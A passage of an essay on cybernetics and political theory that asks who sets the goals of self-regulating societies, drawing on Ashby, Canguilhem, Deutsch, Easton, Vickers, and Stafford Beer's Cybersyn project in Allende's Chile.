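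A control theorist can answer that most people in such studies have no fixed total to reach. Their higher goal may be to do about as well as they can, and success tells them that they can do better than they thought. Later models of goal revision take roughly this form. Schmidt (2012), in *The Setting of Personal Goals as a Bayesian Calibration Process*, a doctoral dissertation, treats goal-setting as Bayesian calibration, which means revising an estimate as new evidence arrives. Gee, Neal and Vancouver (2018), in *A formal model of goal revision in approach and avoidance contexts*, had 60 people set and revise goals while working on a simulation of air traffic control. Their model starts from the performance a person expects and adjusts it for the person's appetite for risk:

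next goal = expected performance + margin

This rule lets a goal rise as long as performance does, so it accounts for the runner. But it takes the margin as given, much as the first equation took *r*. Gee and colleagues suppose that personality and the framing of the goal determine a person's attitude to risk. That may be true, but somebody else chose the framing, and personality brings us back to inheritance and upbringing.

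The reply about higher loops also needs a test, because a theorist who can invent a loop whenever a goal changes is only restating that the goal changed. Powers and colleagues have a method that could help, called the test for the controlled variable. A researcher guesses what an animal is controlling, disturbs it, and sees whether the animal cancels the disturbance. In one project, researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers, which piled mud on the loudspeaker. This suggests that beavers keep the noise of running water near zero, and that they build dams partly to do so. The same approach could test a claim about the runner. If she cuts her target time to earn her club's respect, then earning that respect some other way should make 50 minutes good enough again.

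### Cannon and Canguilhem on social regulation

The regress in a single animal stops at the body's inherited limits. It can stop the same way in a society only if the society has something equivalent, and the physiologist Walter Cannon thought it might. Cannon gave the name homeostasis to the processes that keep a body's temperature, water and blood chemistry steady. He ended his book about them, *The Wisdom of the Body*, with an epilogue on biological and social homeostasis.

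Cannon saw signs of "crude automatic stabilizing processes" in politics. In his examples, a display of conservatism provokes a radical revolt, and then conservatism returns. Loose government brings in reformers, whose strictness soon makes people restless. "Hardly any strong tendency in a nation continues to the stage of disaster", he wrote, because corrective forces arise first. The French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem quotes these passages in a 1955 lecture, translated as *The Problem of Regulation in the Organism and in Society* (2012), and calls the epilogue the weakest part of Cannon's book.

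Canguilhem begins with the relation between illness and cure. The ideal for a sick organism is obviously a healthy organism of the same species. Doctors may disagree about what is wrong with a patient's liver and which drug to try, but they all expect the liver to secrete bile after treatment. The organism's norm, as Canguilhem puts it, is given with its existence. Jonas's claim that living things have needs would explain why. For a society, by contrast, people dispute the ideal itself.

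This leads him to observe that people agree on social ills much more readily than on remedies. He lists child labour, bureaucratic inertia, alcoholism, prostitution and the arbitrary use of police power as ills that people of good faith can agree on. But these same people disagree about reform, and a remedy that some propose may seem to others worse than the ill.

Ashby's acceptable sets show how this happens. Suppose one party will accept only outcome *a*, a second only *b* and a third only *c*, and the country is at *x*. All three agree that something is wrong, because *x* is in nobody's acceptable set, but no outcome would satisfy even two of them. A feedback loop must also detect the direction of an error as well as its existence. Everybody in a country may think its prisons are failing, while half think sentences are too long and the other half think they are too short. The government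 could measure public dissatisfaction accurately and still not know what to do.

Agreement on an ill can still give a society boundaries to regulate within, much as the body's limits do, but it leaves the society's direction within them undecided. When people agree that no child should work in a mine, they set a limit that an inspectorate can enforce. They may still disagree about whether the children should go to a state school, a church school or back to the farm.

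Canguilhem argues that a society is organised but isn't an organism. In his view, an organism's purpose is present in all its parts, whereas a society has no purpose of its own and is closer to a machine or tool that people use. It needs rules and regulation but doesn't regulate itself, so its regulation is "something added on and always precarious". He also denies that the swing Cannon described between conservatives and reformers is a law of social life. He says it makes sense only under a parliamentary regime, which is "a historical invention made to channel discontent".

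He adds a second objection to Cannon's pendulum, taken from the philosopher Henri Bergson. Society's pendulum has a memory, so it never swings back along the same path. A conservative government that follows a radical one usually keeps some of the reforms. The country may therefore avoid every extreme and still change greatly over a century. Cannon's corrective forces would explain at most why the change was gradual, not where it led.

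Canguilhem probably draws the contrast between organisms and societies too sharply. DeCaroli (2021) explains in *Foucault's Milieu* that, in Canguilhem's own biology, neither an organism nor its surroundings are normal by themselves, and only the relation between them can be normal. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, which helps only where there is malaria. A doctor therefore can't always tell what is normal from the body alone. A weaker version of the contrast survives, because people rarely disagree about what a liver is for, while disagreement about what a country is for is an ordinary part of politics.

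A regulator that was "added on" can still be an integral part of a system. Evolution added the thyroid gland, which is no less a part of the body for that. Central banks, courts and customs can likewise become so familiar that people hardly notice them. But the people who live under a central bank can argue about its target, change it or abolish the bank, while cells cannot argue about hormones. Because people can do this, social regulation can be a matter of choice, but it is also precarious.

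DeCaroli contrasts Canguilhem, who rejected the possibility of a cybernetic society, with his former student Michel Foucault, who allowed for one. Foucault studied how states since the eighteenth century have used statistics on births, deaths and health to govern whole populations. Such a state often lets people choose for themselves but arranges the conditions in which they choose. This is feedback on a national scale, and Foucault was surely right that it exists. But the state that measures the birth rate also sets the target for it. His account therefore shows that officials can regulate a population, but not that the population contains its own reference value.

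Canguilhem told his audience that he hadn't proved society is not an organism, and that in such matters there is no proof. His positive proposal is vaguer than his criticism. He regards justice as the highest form of social regulation and says it "has to come from elsewhere", but he doesn't say where. Still, anyone who takes Cannon's side has to name a reference value that a society has merely by existing, as a mammal has a body temperature.

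### Can survival be the final reference value?

Survival is the obvious candidate. The limits on Ashby's essential variables protect it, and the political scientist David Easton later built a theory around the persistence of political systems. Nearly everybody wants their society to survive, so survival might seem to avoid Canguilhem's dispute about ideals.

The first difficulty is deciding what has to survive for a society to survive. Whether a mouse is alive doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people can agree on what happened to a society and still disagree about whether it survived. When the Soviet Union ended in 1991, a state and an economic system disappeared, while the people, cities and languages remained. A communist official and a Lithuanian nationalist could agree on all this and still disagree about whether their society had survived, because the official would consider the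 union essential and the nationalist would consider the nation that had left it essential. People have to choose a society's essential variables before anyone can tell whether they are within limits, and in making that choice they are already setting the society's direction.

Even if people agree on what a society needs to survive, say enough food, no conquest and no civil war, a very large range of policies can meet those reference values. The values don't determine which of several incompatible policies to follow. Japan severely restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, then opened its ports and industrialised very quickly, and it survived under both policies. The need to survive may well have favoured the change in the 1850s, when foreign warships arrived, but for most of the time before that it didn't favour any one policy.

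Ashby's second loop needs no chooser, but it has two problems as a source of a society's goals. If a famine or a defeat pushes a society's essential variables past their limits, its institutions keep changing until the crisis ends. Some revolutions look like this. Canguilhem comes close to the same picture when he says that societies have survived only through crises, and through the exceptional people who invent a way out in the middle of the danger. The first problem is that the homeostat's switches stop at the first setting that works, so a society that changed in this way would keep whatever arrangement was in force when the famine ended, whether that was a republic or a military dictatorship. The second is that people have to live through each of a society's trials, and some die, while the homeostat's magnets can swing to the side a thousand times without harm.

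Survival isn't always what people put first, either. Ashby raises the problem for individuals when he asks whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse was better adapted than Archimedes. He admits that the question isn't easy to answer and says he is dealing mainly with simpler creatures. Whole communities can also put other things first. In 416 BC the Athenians offered the island city of Melos safety in return for submission and tribute. The Melians refused, partly because they hoped for Spartan help, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The Melians may have been unwise, but they understood the offer and cared enough about independence to risk the city for it. If survival is the final reference value, their choice has to count as a malfunction.

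Ashby supplied a good reason for not judging societies by survival alone, though he may not have intended to. In one of the aphorisms on the Cybernetics Society's page, he asks which organisation better withstood the Spaniards, the Aztecs of Mexico or the jungle of the Amazon. The jungle withstood them far better. Knowing this in advance would hardly have convinced an Aztec that Mexico ought to become a jungle, though it might have prompted him to build higher walls or look for better allies.

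## Where do goals come from in the political theories of Deutsch, Easton and Vickers?

The need to survive rules out very few policies, so a self-steering society must get most of its reference values elsewhere. In the 1960s, three writers who drew on cybernetics or systems theory looked for the source of these values in politics. The political scientist Karl Deutsch thought governments could learn new goals as well as new methods. David Easton, also a political scientist, traced goals to the demands people make. Geoffrey Vickers, a lawyer and administrator, thought people form their standards by using them.

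The US Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, known as Humphrey–Hawkins, set goals of 4% unemployment and 3% inflation for 1983. It also required that measures against inflation not impede progress on unemployment. In 1983 inflation was 3.2% and unemployment was 9.6%. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had kept interest rates high until inflation fell, which raised unemployment to its highest level since the 1930s. A theory of political goals, whether Deutsch's, Easton's or Vickers's, should explain how the 4% goal got into the law and why the country then pursued the inflation goal instead.

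### Deutsch and governments that learn

Deutsch worked with Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), he suggested treating government a little less as a problem of power and a little more as one of steering, which he thought was a problem of communication. In *Cibernetica e ordine sociale*, Carradore (2013) calls the book the first systematic attempt to apply cybernetic concepts to political theory.

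Deutsch compares governing to driving on an icy road. The driver has to notice a skid early enough to correct it with a small turn of the wheel, because a late or violent turn makes it worse. How well a government steers depends on its gain and on three other quantities. Load is the amount and speed of change in the target's position, lag is how far the government trails behind the target, and lead is how far ahead of the latest reports the government can predict accurately. For unemployment, the load might come from a wave of factory closures, and the lag might include the months before new spending reaches workers. These quantities help determine whether a government can reach 4% unemployment, but not whether it should try.

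Deutsch thought political goals usually change while they are being pursued. *Mechanism, Organism, and Society* (Deutsch, 1951) mentions "goal changing feedbacks" in connection with Faust, the scholar of legend who keeps wanting more than he has. In goal-changing feedback, the result of an action rearranges the system's internal structure, including the part that holds the goal, so the system then pursues a different goal.

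Suppose a ministry builds roads to provide work in a slump. The road schemes turn out to teach people trades, the ministry promotes the officials who run the training, and ten years later it judges itself by the number of people it has trained. Nobody outside the ministry had to supply the new goal. Jonas's objection to the torpedo example has less force here because officials have purposes of their own.

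Ashby's homeostat searched through random settings, whereas Deutsch's government can use its memory. Deutsch wrote in the 1951 article that people store traces of past events as symbols and can recombine them in new patterns. In *Political Self-awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty* (2020), a reprinted chapter of *The Nerves of Government*, he explains that a political system can also store images of its goals. He also distinguishes primary messages, which are about events outside the system, from secondary messages, which are about other messages. His account of consciousness depends on this distinction, because a system "knows" that it "knows" through secondary messages. For example, a report that two million people are out of work is a primary message, and a memo noting that the cabinet discusses this report every month but never discusses wages is a secondary one. Without such memos, a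 government could hardly reconsider its goals on purpose.

In Deutsch's theory, will keeps a government from constantly reconsidering its goals. He defines will as a fairly settled pattern of preferences and inhibitions, which a group derives from its past and uses to guide its actions and restrict its later experience. A government with no will would drop a goal at the first bad headline, while too much will would lead it to ignore the news altogether.

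For Deutsch, power means being able to make the other side give way, and so not having to learn. This is the closest he comes to explaining what happened in 1983. Both goals were in the same Act, but the Federal Reserve sets interest rates without needing the consent of Congress or the president, so it could keep pursuing low inflation and leave everyone else to adjust. Such power helps explain which goals last, but not why anyone held them in the first place.

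Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, summarises Deutsch's view that a system with blocked or misdirected learning can't survive indefinitely, and that great empires may have perished from too much power because it dulled their sensitivity to their surroundings. Alker, in *The Power of Networks*, quotes Deutsch's test for extreme nationalism, which is how far a nation's favourite messages override urgent and relevant ones from reality. Deutsch also warned that a large political system may be slower-witted than the people in it.

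Deutsch's 1951 article describes how army ants follow one another so closely that a column can bend into a circle. The ants then march round it until most of them are dead, even though each is responding correctly to its neighbours. According to Carradore, Deutsch worried that modern states tend to have no institution that keeps their limits in view, and even encourage citizens to reject the idea of limits in favour of unlimited sovereignty.

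All this describes how a polity can change its goals, but it's less clear that it explains which goals a polity adopts. Memory looks like the best candidate for an explanation. It explains why West Germans in the 1950s had both the hyperinflation of 1923 and the mass unemployment of the early 1930s in mind, but not why the 1957 law that founded their central bank gave priority to safeguarding the currency. In Deutsch's diagram, as Seibel describes it, memories reach the decision centre through a filter that selects those useful for the purpose in hand, so there must already be a purpose before the filter can select them.

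Deutsch also ranked goals. The lowest is immediate satisfaction, followed by self-preservation and then the preservation of the group or society. The highest is the preservation of goal-seeking itself, even beyond the life of any particular group. Carradore's illustrations of this top rank include a belief in the value of a race that people use to justify exterminating others, though Deutsch, who hoped for a world without coercion, surely meant the rank to be humane. If such a doctrine can occupy the highest rank, a society can't use the ranking to decide which principles to adopt.

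Seibel concludes that the only norm that follows from Deutsch's theory is to preserve and extend the capacity to learn. West German writers took up the theory enthusiastically in the late 1960s, but he argues that most of their designs failed because people didn't agree on how to define happiness or prosperity or where to set the targets.

The norm does have content, since it counts against any goal that would leave a society unable to change its goals later. Deutsch included the ability to change goals among his measures of political growth, as well as growth in self-determination. But a secret police force that gets better every year at finding dissidents is also learning. Deutsch could reply that a police state makes people too afraid to tell the government the truth. He thought one could write the history of revolutions as a history of governments that were badly informed about their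 own countries.

The reply works only where a bad goal damages a government's information, and many disputed goals don't damage it. Váňa, in *Aplikovatelnost teorie komunikace na zkoumání politických systémů*, adapts Deutsch's theory to study the fall of the Eastern bloc and lists six abilities a viable political system needs: creating, receiving and processing information, and making, applying and reflecting on decisions. A government could do all six equally well whether it aimed for 4% or 6% unemployment.

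### Easton's demands and the persistence of the system

Easton put the content of goals where most democrats would look for it, in what people ask for. His political system consists of the interactions through which a society allocates valued things authoritatively, meaning that people think they must or ought to accept the result. *The Political Science Reviewer* carried a detailed critical account of the theory, *David Easton's Political Theory*, which sets out its feedback loop in four phases:

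1. The authorities produce decisions and actions.
2. Members of the system respond by changing their demands or their support.
3. Information about the response returns to the authorities.
4. The authorities react with further decisions, which start another cycle.

A want becomes a demand only if somebody voices it. Easton calls people whose roles allow them to voice wants "gatekeepers", such as party officials or union leaders. Cultural norms also affect which wants seem fit for political action. Further inside the system, other gatekeepers combine, alter or drop demands, and only a few become issues that the authorities seriously consider.

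The 4% goal has a history of this kind. In 1974 Representative Augustus Hawkins introduced a bill that would have given Americans who were able and willing to work an enforceable right to a job. By 1978, economists, senators and the White House had helped turn this demand into a numerical goal with a deadline. It was accompanied by a goal for inflation, and nobody could sue over either. Easton's account is more useful here than Deutsch's because it directs attention to the people who made the demand and those who changed it on its way to becoming law.

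Easton says little about why people want what they want, or why one demand gets past the gatekeepers and another doesn't. He introduced his approach in *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* (1957) as "a mere orientation to the problem of theory", so it would be unfair to expect it to predict a specific figure such as 4%. But he also left the content of decisions aside on purpose. He classed theories of power, interest groups and decision-making as theories about what gets allocated. His own theory is about how a system capable of allocating anything manages to persist, a question he thought came first.

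Too many demands or too little support puts a political system under stress. The authorities can relieve the stress by satisfying some demands or by using force. They can also teach an ideology or hold ceremonies to build diffuse support, a general loyalty that doesn't depend on particular benefits. If nothing else works, the system can transform itself. According to Easton, outsiders set the goals of a technological system such as a thermostat in advance, whereas the members of a social system can choose new goals if the old ones don't help it to persist.

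This gives goals a second origin, which is hard to reconcile with the first. If goals come from people's demands, then the people are Ashby's *C* and the authorities are *R*. But authorities who teach an ideology, or discourage a want before anybody voices it, help determine the demands they are supposed to act on. Hawkins's constituents might have asked for less if officials had persuaded them that unemployment was mostly the fault of the unemployed. An explanation of persistence can start at any point in Easton's loop, because every phase affects the next. But identifying who sets the goals requires knowing which demands people would have made without the authorities' influence, and the theory has no way of separating those out.

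Critics found Easton's theory conservative because a science of how political systems last seems to favor whatever exists. Easton replied that they had confused persistence with maintenance. He asked only how a society goes on having some kind of political system, unlike the rival functionalists he had in mind, who asked how it keeps itself stable. In his account, a system could persist "even though everything else associated with it changes continuously and radically".

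By this definition, a revolution can be a way for a political system to persist. Easton holds that the British system has lasted since medieval times, and the French one at least since the Revolution, through monarchies, empires and republics. A system fails to persist only when a society stops making binding allocations altogether, perhaps because an epidemic has destroyed the society or everyone has emigrated.

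That is a good answer to the charge of conservatism, but it leaves persistence almost no influence on the choice of goals. *David Easton's Political Theory* objects that persistence in this sense can hardly fail. In Ashby's terms, the acceptable set has become so large that nearly every outcome falls inside it. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 without ending the country's political system, so the need to persist can't explain why Congress settled on 4%, or why the country put up with 9.6%.

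Easton could have defined persistence more narrowly, as the survival of a particular regime such as constitutional democracy. This definition is closer to ordinary usage and to Aristotle's view that a political community becomes a different one when its regime changes. Persistence would then favour some goals over others, such as keeping unemployment low, because mass unemployment can help to bring down a democracy, as it did in Germany in the early 1930s. But a theory that favours goals because they preserve the present regime is open to the charge that Easton wanted to avoid, and it's hard to see how he could have let persistence select the goals without facing it.

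The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas found a related difficulty. A society can change its goal values to survive, so the same change can equally well be described as learning or as collapse. An American who thinks the government owes people jobs might see the abandonment of the 4% goal as collapse, while a central banker might see it as learning.

Easton came to agree that something was missing. Radical political scientists were accusing their discipline of neglecting values, and in his 1969 presidential address to the American Political Science Association he called for bold speculation about new kinds of political system. He also gave building theories about values the same standing as scientific theory. He was returning to his position of around 1950, when he had wanted political theorists to help citizens and statesmen think about their goals. The systems theory he developed in between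 doesn't show how anybody would do this.

### Vickers and standards that change in use

Vickers had made such decisions himself, as a solicitor and then as a member of Britain's National Coal Board. In *The Art of Judgment* (1965) he argued that most policy keeps relations within acceptable limits rather than pursuing goals. People are finished with a goal once they reach it, so a life of pure goal-seeking would be permanently dissatisfying apart from the brief moments of success. A local council spends most of its time maintaining relations such as those between the number of houses and the number of families, or between its spending and its income. Vickers called the standards for such relations norms. He thought that much policy is even more defensive and aims to avoid thresholds beyond which a change would feed on itself and be hard to reverse.

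The goal of 4% unemployment by 1983 looks odd from this point of view. The people who campaigned for it wanted a tolerable relation between the number of people looking for work and the number of jobs, year after year, not just to reach 4% once, but a target with a date was what Congress could pass.

A norm might still be only a reference value that people hold for a long time, which would leave its origin unexplained. Vickers's explanation begins with what he called an appreciative system, which he described as "categories for classifying and criteria for valuing experience" (quoted in *TB872*, Belshaw's notes for an Open University course). The categories and criteria depend on one another, so a change in one is likely to affect others. Vickers called the state of the whole system at a given time its "setting", and applied the term both to individuals and to what the members of a group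 or culture have in common.

The categories can matter as much as the criteria. American statisticians count people without a job as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, or are waiting for an employer to recall them. Someone who gives up looking therefore soon drops out of the figures. People had to decide whose lack of work was a problem before anyone could judge that 9.6% was too high, and a broader category would have raised the 1983 figure. The nitroglycerin worker's supervisor also had to decide what to measure, but he could do it just once. Vickers expected people to revise their categories in the same arguments where they dispute the level.

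Vickers thought these arguments change the people who take part in them. People use their existing standards to decide what to notice in a situation, and then compare it with "what we expect or desire or think right or acceptable". Discussing the result makes them put half-formed views into words, and he held that people change by hearing themselves talk as well as by listening to others. They then bring the altered standards to the next case.

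The common law works in much the same way. A judge deciding whether an old rule about carriages covers motor cars applies the rule and, in doing so, changes what it means for the next judge. In the heated room, comparing the temperature with the setting does not change the setting, but in Vickers's account each comparison can move the standard, so his account covers direction-setting as well as regulation.

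Vickers gave feedback a smaller role than Deutsch and Easton did. He wrote that events contradicting people's picture of the world seldom reveal what is wrong with it, and that feedback is "often no more informative than the return of an undelivered letter". If the goal was 4% unemployment and the rate is 9.6%, something has gone wrong, but people can't tell from the figure alone whether the policy, the goal or the theory of the economy needs to change. He thought feed-forward, the mental rehearsal of possible futures, played a far larger role in deliberate action.

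The later history of the 4% figure fits his account fairly well. President Kennedy's economic advisers had adopted 4% unemployment as an interim target in 1962. By the 1980s many economists believed that inflation would keep rising if unemployment stayed below about 6%, and 6% came to seem acceptable. Unemployment then fell to 4% in 2000 and 3.5% in 2019 without inflation rising sharply, and economists lowered their estimates of that threshold.

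The move from 4% to 6% may have been an honest attempt to learn what the economy could sustain. It may also have been goal drift, in which a reference value moves towards whatever the system already delivers. Vickers observed that when an institution is failing to meet its standards, people first lower the standards. Because judgements of fact and of value change together in an appreciative system, his account allows for the two possibilities but offers no test for telling them apart while the change is going on.

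Ashby's general argument applies to Vickers as well, so the rule by which standards change with use must be either fixed or open to outside influence. Vickers could accept this, because he never claimed there was a fixed standard at the top, and for any one person the outside influences include other people's arguments. A group can criticise any one of its standards by appeal to the others, as judges do when they overturn a precedent. But a society's standards may then move in a direction that none of its members chose, through thousands of judgements that each seemed reasonable at the time.

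Even if people did choose the goals, it matters which people. Vickers writes of common settings that give coherence to societies, but Americans had no common setting on unemployment in 1980. To a bond trader, a rate of 4% might have been a warning of inflation. Coretta Scott King, who had campaigned for full employment legislation, saw jobs as a goal the civil rights movement had not yet achieved. Both were making the kind of judgement Vickers describes, and either might have persuaded the other. But interest rates depended on the judgement of a Federal Reserve committee with twelve voting members. Vickers's account fits that committee as well as it fits a national debate, and gives no reason to prefer either for deciding how much unemployment is acceptable.

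Vickers recognised that institutions differ in how far they set their own standards and how far an outside body imposes them, and he placed most of them somewhere in between. This helps to identify who has authority in a particular case, but it doesn't settle who ought to have it. He came closer to an answer later, when he wrote that people involved in a situation may see things that an outside observer can't, and that social scientists need the experience of agents as much as the findings of observers. That is a good reason for the committee to consult people who are out of work, but its members could do so conscientiously and still decide by their own standards.

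## Who decides policy in Stafford Beer's model, and who decided it in Chile?

A central banker, a bond trader and Coretta Scott King could all judge unemployment in the way Vickers describes, and he gave no rule for choosing among their judgements. The British management consultant Stafford Beer, who built on Ashby's work, assigned that choice to System Five, the function that he held decides policy in every lasting organisation. From 1971 to 1973 he helped the government of Chile apply his ideas to its nationalised industries, so his is one of the few cybernetic theories of government that have been tried in practice.

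### System Five

*The Cybernetic Brain*, a history of British cybernetics, describes Beer's 1960 scheme for a factory that would adapt to its market without human intervention. Managers would still set the direction. They would oversee such factories and decide which to promote or hold back, using criteria that came from outside production.

His later Viable System Model is more general. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, calls a system viable if it is capable of independent existence, and argues that anything viable, from a person to a state, needs five functions. In a city bus company they might look like this:

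1. System One does the work. It consists of the depots that run the buses.
2. System Two stops the depots from getting in one another's way, for example with a common timetable.
3. System Three manages the company as it is now, and shares out money, buses and drivers.
4. System Four studies the outside world and the future, such as a planned railway or a ban on diesel.
5. System Five decides what the company is for and what its policy should be.

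Each depot is a viable system with five functions of its own, and the company is part of the System One of a larger system, such as the city. Beer calls this nesting recursion. In *Diagnosing the System*, Beer (1985) warns readers not to treat the five functions as departments on an organisation chart, because senior managers are all involved in Systems Three, Four and Five.

Suppose the company has £10 million to spend. The people doing System Three's work want to replace worn-out diesel engines, while those doing System Four's want charging points, because they expect the city to ban diesel within ten years. Both may have their figures right, since one group is judging by this year's service and the other by the service in ten years. Beer wants the two groups in constant contact, so that the first doesn't focus too narrowly and the second doesn't plan unrealistically. If they still disagree,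 the people doing System Five's work must settle it by deciding what kind of company it is. A company that exists to give poor suburbs a cheap service might buy the engines, and one that exists to clean up the city's air might buy the charging points.

This is why Beer says that System Five closes the system. Without it, someone outside the system would have to settle every conflict between present and future needs. He admits that he might have counted the functions differently, but he insists on the "logical closure" because only closure determines an identity.

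Closure ends the regress inside the organisation, but Ashby's general argument still applies, so the organisation's identity must be either fixed or open to outside influence. Beer more or less accepts this. When a manager asks what business "we" are in, Beer asks who "we" are, and lists shareholders, employees, customers, tax officials and environmentalists among those who would give different answers. He calls choosing the members of System Five "a profoundly difficult job". His model therefore has a position for Ashby's controller but no rule for choosing who fills it.

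### What Cybersyn measured

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in November 1970 after beating the right-wing candidate by 1.3% of the vote. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the largest mining companies and 68 other private firms. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) describes how the state development agency, Corfo, struggled to manage so many companies. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer who was Corfo's technical manager, wrote to Beer for advice. Beer arrived in November, and the project that followed became known as Cybersyn.

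People were already fighting over the policy that Cybersyn was meant to serve. Fewer than a quarter of the firms the state expropriated in Allende's first year were on the government's original list. Workers had seized some factories, at times against the president's wishes. The Christian Democrats wanted every expropriation to require Congress's approval.

Engineers from Corfo and a state technology institute visited factories, met workers and managers, and drew flow charts of production. For each plant they chose about five critical variables, such as its use of energy or raw materials. They also measured "social unease" as the share of the workforce absent on a given day.

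Beer's method turned such figures into ratios. If a mill makes 80 tonnes of cloth a day and could make 100 with its present equipment, its productivity is 80/100, or 0.8. If investment in its bottlenecks would raise that capacity to 125 tonnes, its overall performance is 80/125, or 0.64. Both denominators depend on somebody's judgement of what the mill could produce, and neither ratio measures whether Chile needed more cloth.

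A computer program called Cyberstride discarded figures within an acceptable range and reported those outside it. It also used past figures to forecast trends, so that Corfo could act before a problem became serious. Such forecasts can show that a factory is departing from its usual output, but not whether that output was good enough.

Beer called the resulting alerts "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. An alert was to go first to the factory's "interventor", the manager the government had appointed to replace the old one. The engineers gave each plant a recovery time. If the problem lasted longer than that, the alert would go up to the committee for that industry, then to Corfo's general management and finally to its top directors. Beer described setting the recovery times as "designing freedom", since a longer time gave a plant more room to solve its own problems. Like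 a regulator, the plant could choose how to get back inside its limits but not what those limits were.

Cybersyn was more centralised in practice than in design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office sent each day's results straight to Corfo without notifying the interventors. Espejo, a leading member of the team, recalls in a 2022 reassessment, *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, that data and reports took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time".

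The table compares the plans with what existed when the project ended in September 1973.

| Part | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Link every nationalised firm to Santiago | In regular government use |
| Cyberstride | Detect problems and pass alerts up level by level | First printout in March 1972; alerts didn't follow the planned route |
| Economic simulator | Test policies before adopting them | Never left the experimental stage |
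| Operations room | Give senior officials, and later workers' committees, a place to decide | Prototype finished in December 1972 but never in operation |
| Workers' training | Teach workers' committees to use the system | Beer had begun to prepare it |
| Approval meters | Let the public signal its satisfaction to the government | Never in use |

State officials and the heads of firms set Cybersyn's reference values. Medina reproduces a chart that puts Corfo's executive vice-president and general directorate in System Five. Within a single firm, the interventor held that position and decided on general direction and required output. Allende had also said that firms would have to carry out the government's production plans. Workers could influence what the engineers measured, but they had no place in System Five.

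### The strike of October 1972

Cybersyn's greatest success came in October 1972, when truck owners, shopkeepers and professional associations tried to paralyse the economy in protest at nationalisation. Flores's staff used the telex network, which carried some 2,000 messages a day, to find fuel, spare parts and open roads. An official at Corfo said the network helped coordinate about 200 loyal trucks against a strike by 40,000 truckers. The government survived, and Allende made Flores minister of economics.

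This was impressive as regulation, but the strikers, unlike a cold spell acting on a heated room, objected to the reference value itself, which was the government's policy. A telex about a missing truck was the same whether the truck had a broken axle or its driver opposed socialism, and a worker with flu added as much to "social unease" as one on strike.

The strike also drew the country's policy-makers into daily operations. Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) recounts Flores's proposal for a command centre in the presidential palace that would bring together about 35 people, including the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade unionists. Beer called the danger in this the collapse of Five into Three. He writes that members of System Five have usually risen from System Three, and when something goes wrong they dive into the kind of problem they know best and never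 come out. He compares such an organisation to a cat without its higher brain, which kicks when somebody prods it but can't plan. Chile's leaders had little choice in October, because they couldn't plan anything if the government fell. Still, Cybersyn helped them most with an operational task, moving trucks.

### Allende's answer and the approval meters

Beer often told the story of explaining his model to Allende. He went through the five systems in order, and when he reached System Five, at the top, he was about to say that it was Allende himself. Allende leaned back and said that at last they had come to the people. Beer's 1989 paper places the conversation in 1972, but Medina dates the meeting to 12 November 1971. She notes that all versions of the anecdote rest on Beer's account, though she also interviewed the interpreter, Roberto Cañete.

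The remark can mean either that the people have the final say and may overrule their president, or that the president embodies the people, so that his decisions are theirs. Medina finds that Allende generally equated political leadership with the popular will, and Beer suggested that "perhaps the president embodies the people". On the second reading, nobody could show that the people disagreed with the president, but Chileans clearly disagreed with one another. Allende had won the presidency with just over 36% of the vote, and in the congressional elections of March 1973 his coalition received about 44% and its opponents about 55%.

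Beer proposed a way for the public to reach the government between elections. In a handwritten report on Project Cyberfolk, he described "algedonic meters" that would measure how happy Chileans were with their government at any given time. Medina presents this as a new form of real-time communication that would let people convey their feelings directly to the government.

A meter like this shows only pleasure or pain. If approval fell after a factory changed hands, some people might want the government to return the factory and others might want it to seize ten more. Canguilhem had seen the same difficulty with social ills. The government would also choose how to respond. It could change the policy or try to raise the reading with more cheerful broadcasts, much as the nitroglycerin worker cooled his thermometer.

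The meters could have given the public some control if a law had obliged the government to withdraw any measure whose approval fell below, say, 40%. People would have had a veto, though somebody would still have had to choose the threshold and draft the measures. Without such a law, whoever runs the feedback channel decides how much weight to give the readings, whether that is a ministry in 1972 or a company that consults the public about AI today.

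On 8 September 1973 Allende asked for the operations room to be moved into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. Beer later said that a "gang of thugs" had taken over the presidency. He clearly thought they had no right to System Five, but his reasons must have come from his politics, because a general can perform all five functions as well as an elected president.

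### Ulrich's critique

The Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich made this gap his main objection in a 1981 article, "A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason". The title alludes to Immanuel Kant, who distinguished theoretical reason, which explains what is, from practical reason, which helps people decide what ought to be. Ulrich argued that Beer had supplied only theoretical reason, because his model can explain how an organisation stays viable but doesn't help its members choose their purposes.

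Ulrich's argument centers on a distinction between intrinsic control and intrinsic motivation, which Thomas (2006) explains in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* A system has intrinsic control if it can keep itself stable without an external controller, and intrinsic motivation if it chooses for itself and takes responsibility for the choice. Ulrich described Beer's ideal as "one of intrinsic control, but extrinsic motivation". Jonas had described the self-steering torpedo in nearly the same way, but Ulrich was writing about factories, where people already had purposes.

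In Ulrich's view, Cybersyn was built to make production efficient. He thought it might help workers produce more, but that it treated them as "better tools of industrial production" and was a missed chance to make the workplace democratic. He called this "mere tool design" and judged the result closer to "managerial fascism" than to democratic socialism. The charge of fascism is excessive for a half-built system in a country where the government's opponents could win elections and halt road freight.

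The claim that the tool could serve almost any purpose has held up much better. Its method of detecting errors stayed much the same while its purposes changed completely. General Carlos Prats, the head of Chile's armed forces, was interested in the operations room's military uses. After the coup, Espejo and his students in Britain developed a new version of Cyberstride, and his company worked to introduce it at firms including the German chemical company Hoechst. Uruguay's government adapted the same software for its president's office.

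Ulrich also wanted planners to answer to people not involved in the planning. His 1983 book on social planning proposes questions to ask about any plan, including whom it should serve, who should decide, and who speaks for the people it affects but doesn't involve. Beer's five functions don't require anyone to ask these questions. In Chile, the questions would have applied to truck owners who feared losing their businesses as well as to textile workers.

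### The replies of Beer's defenders

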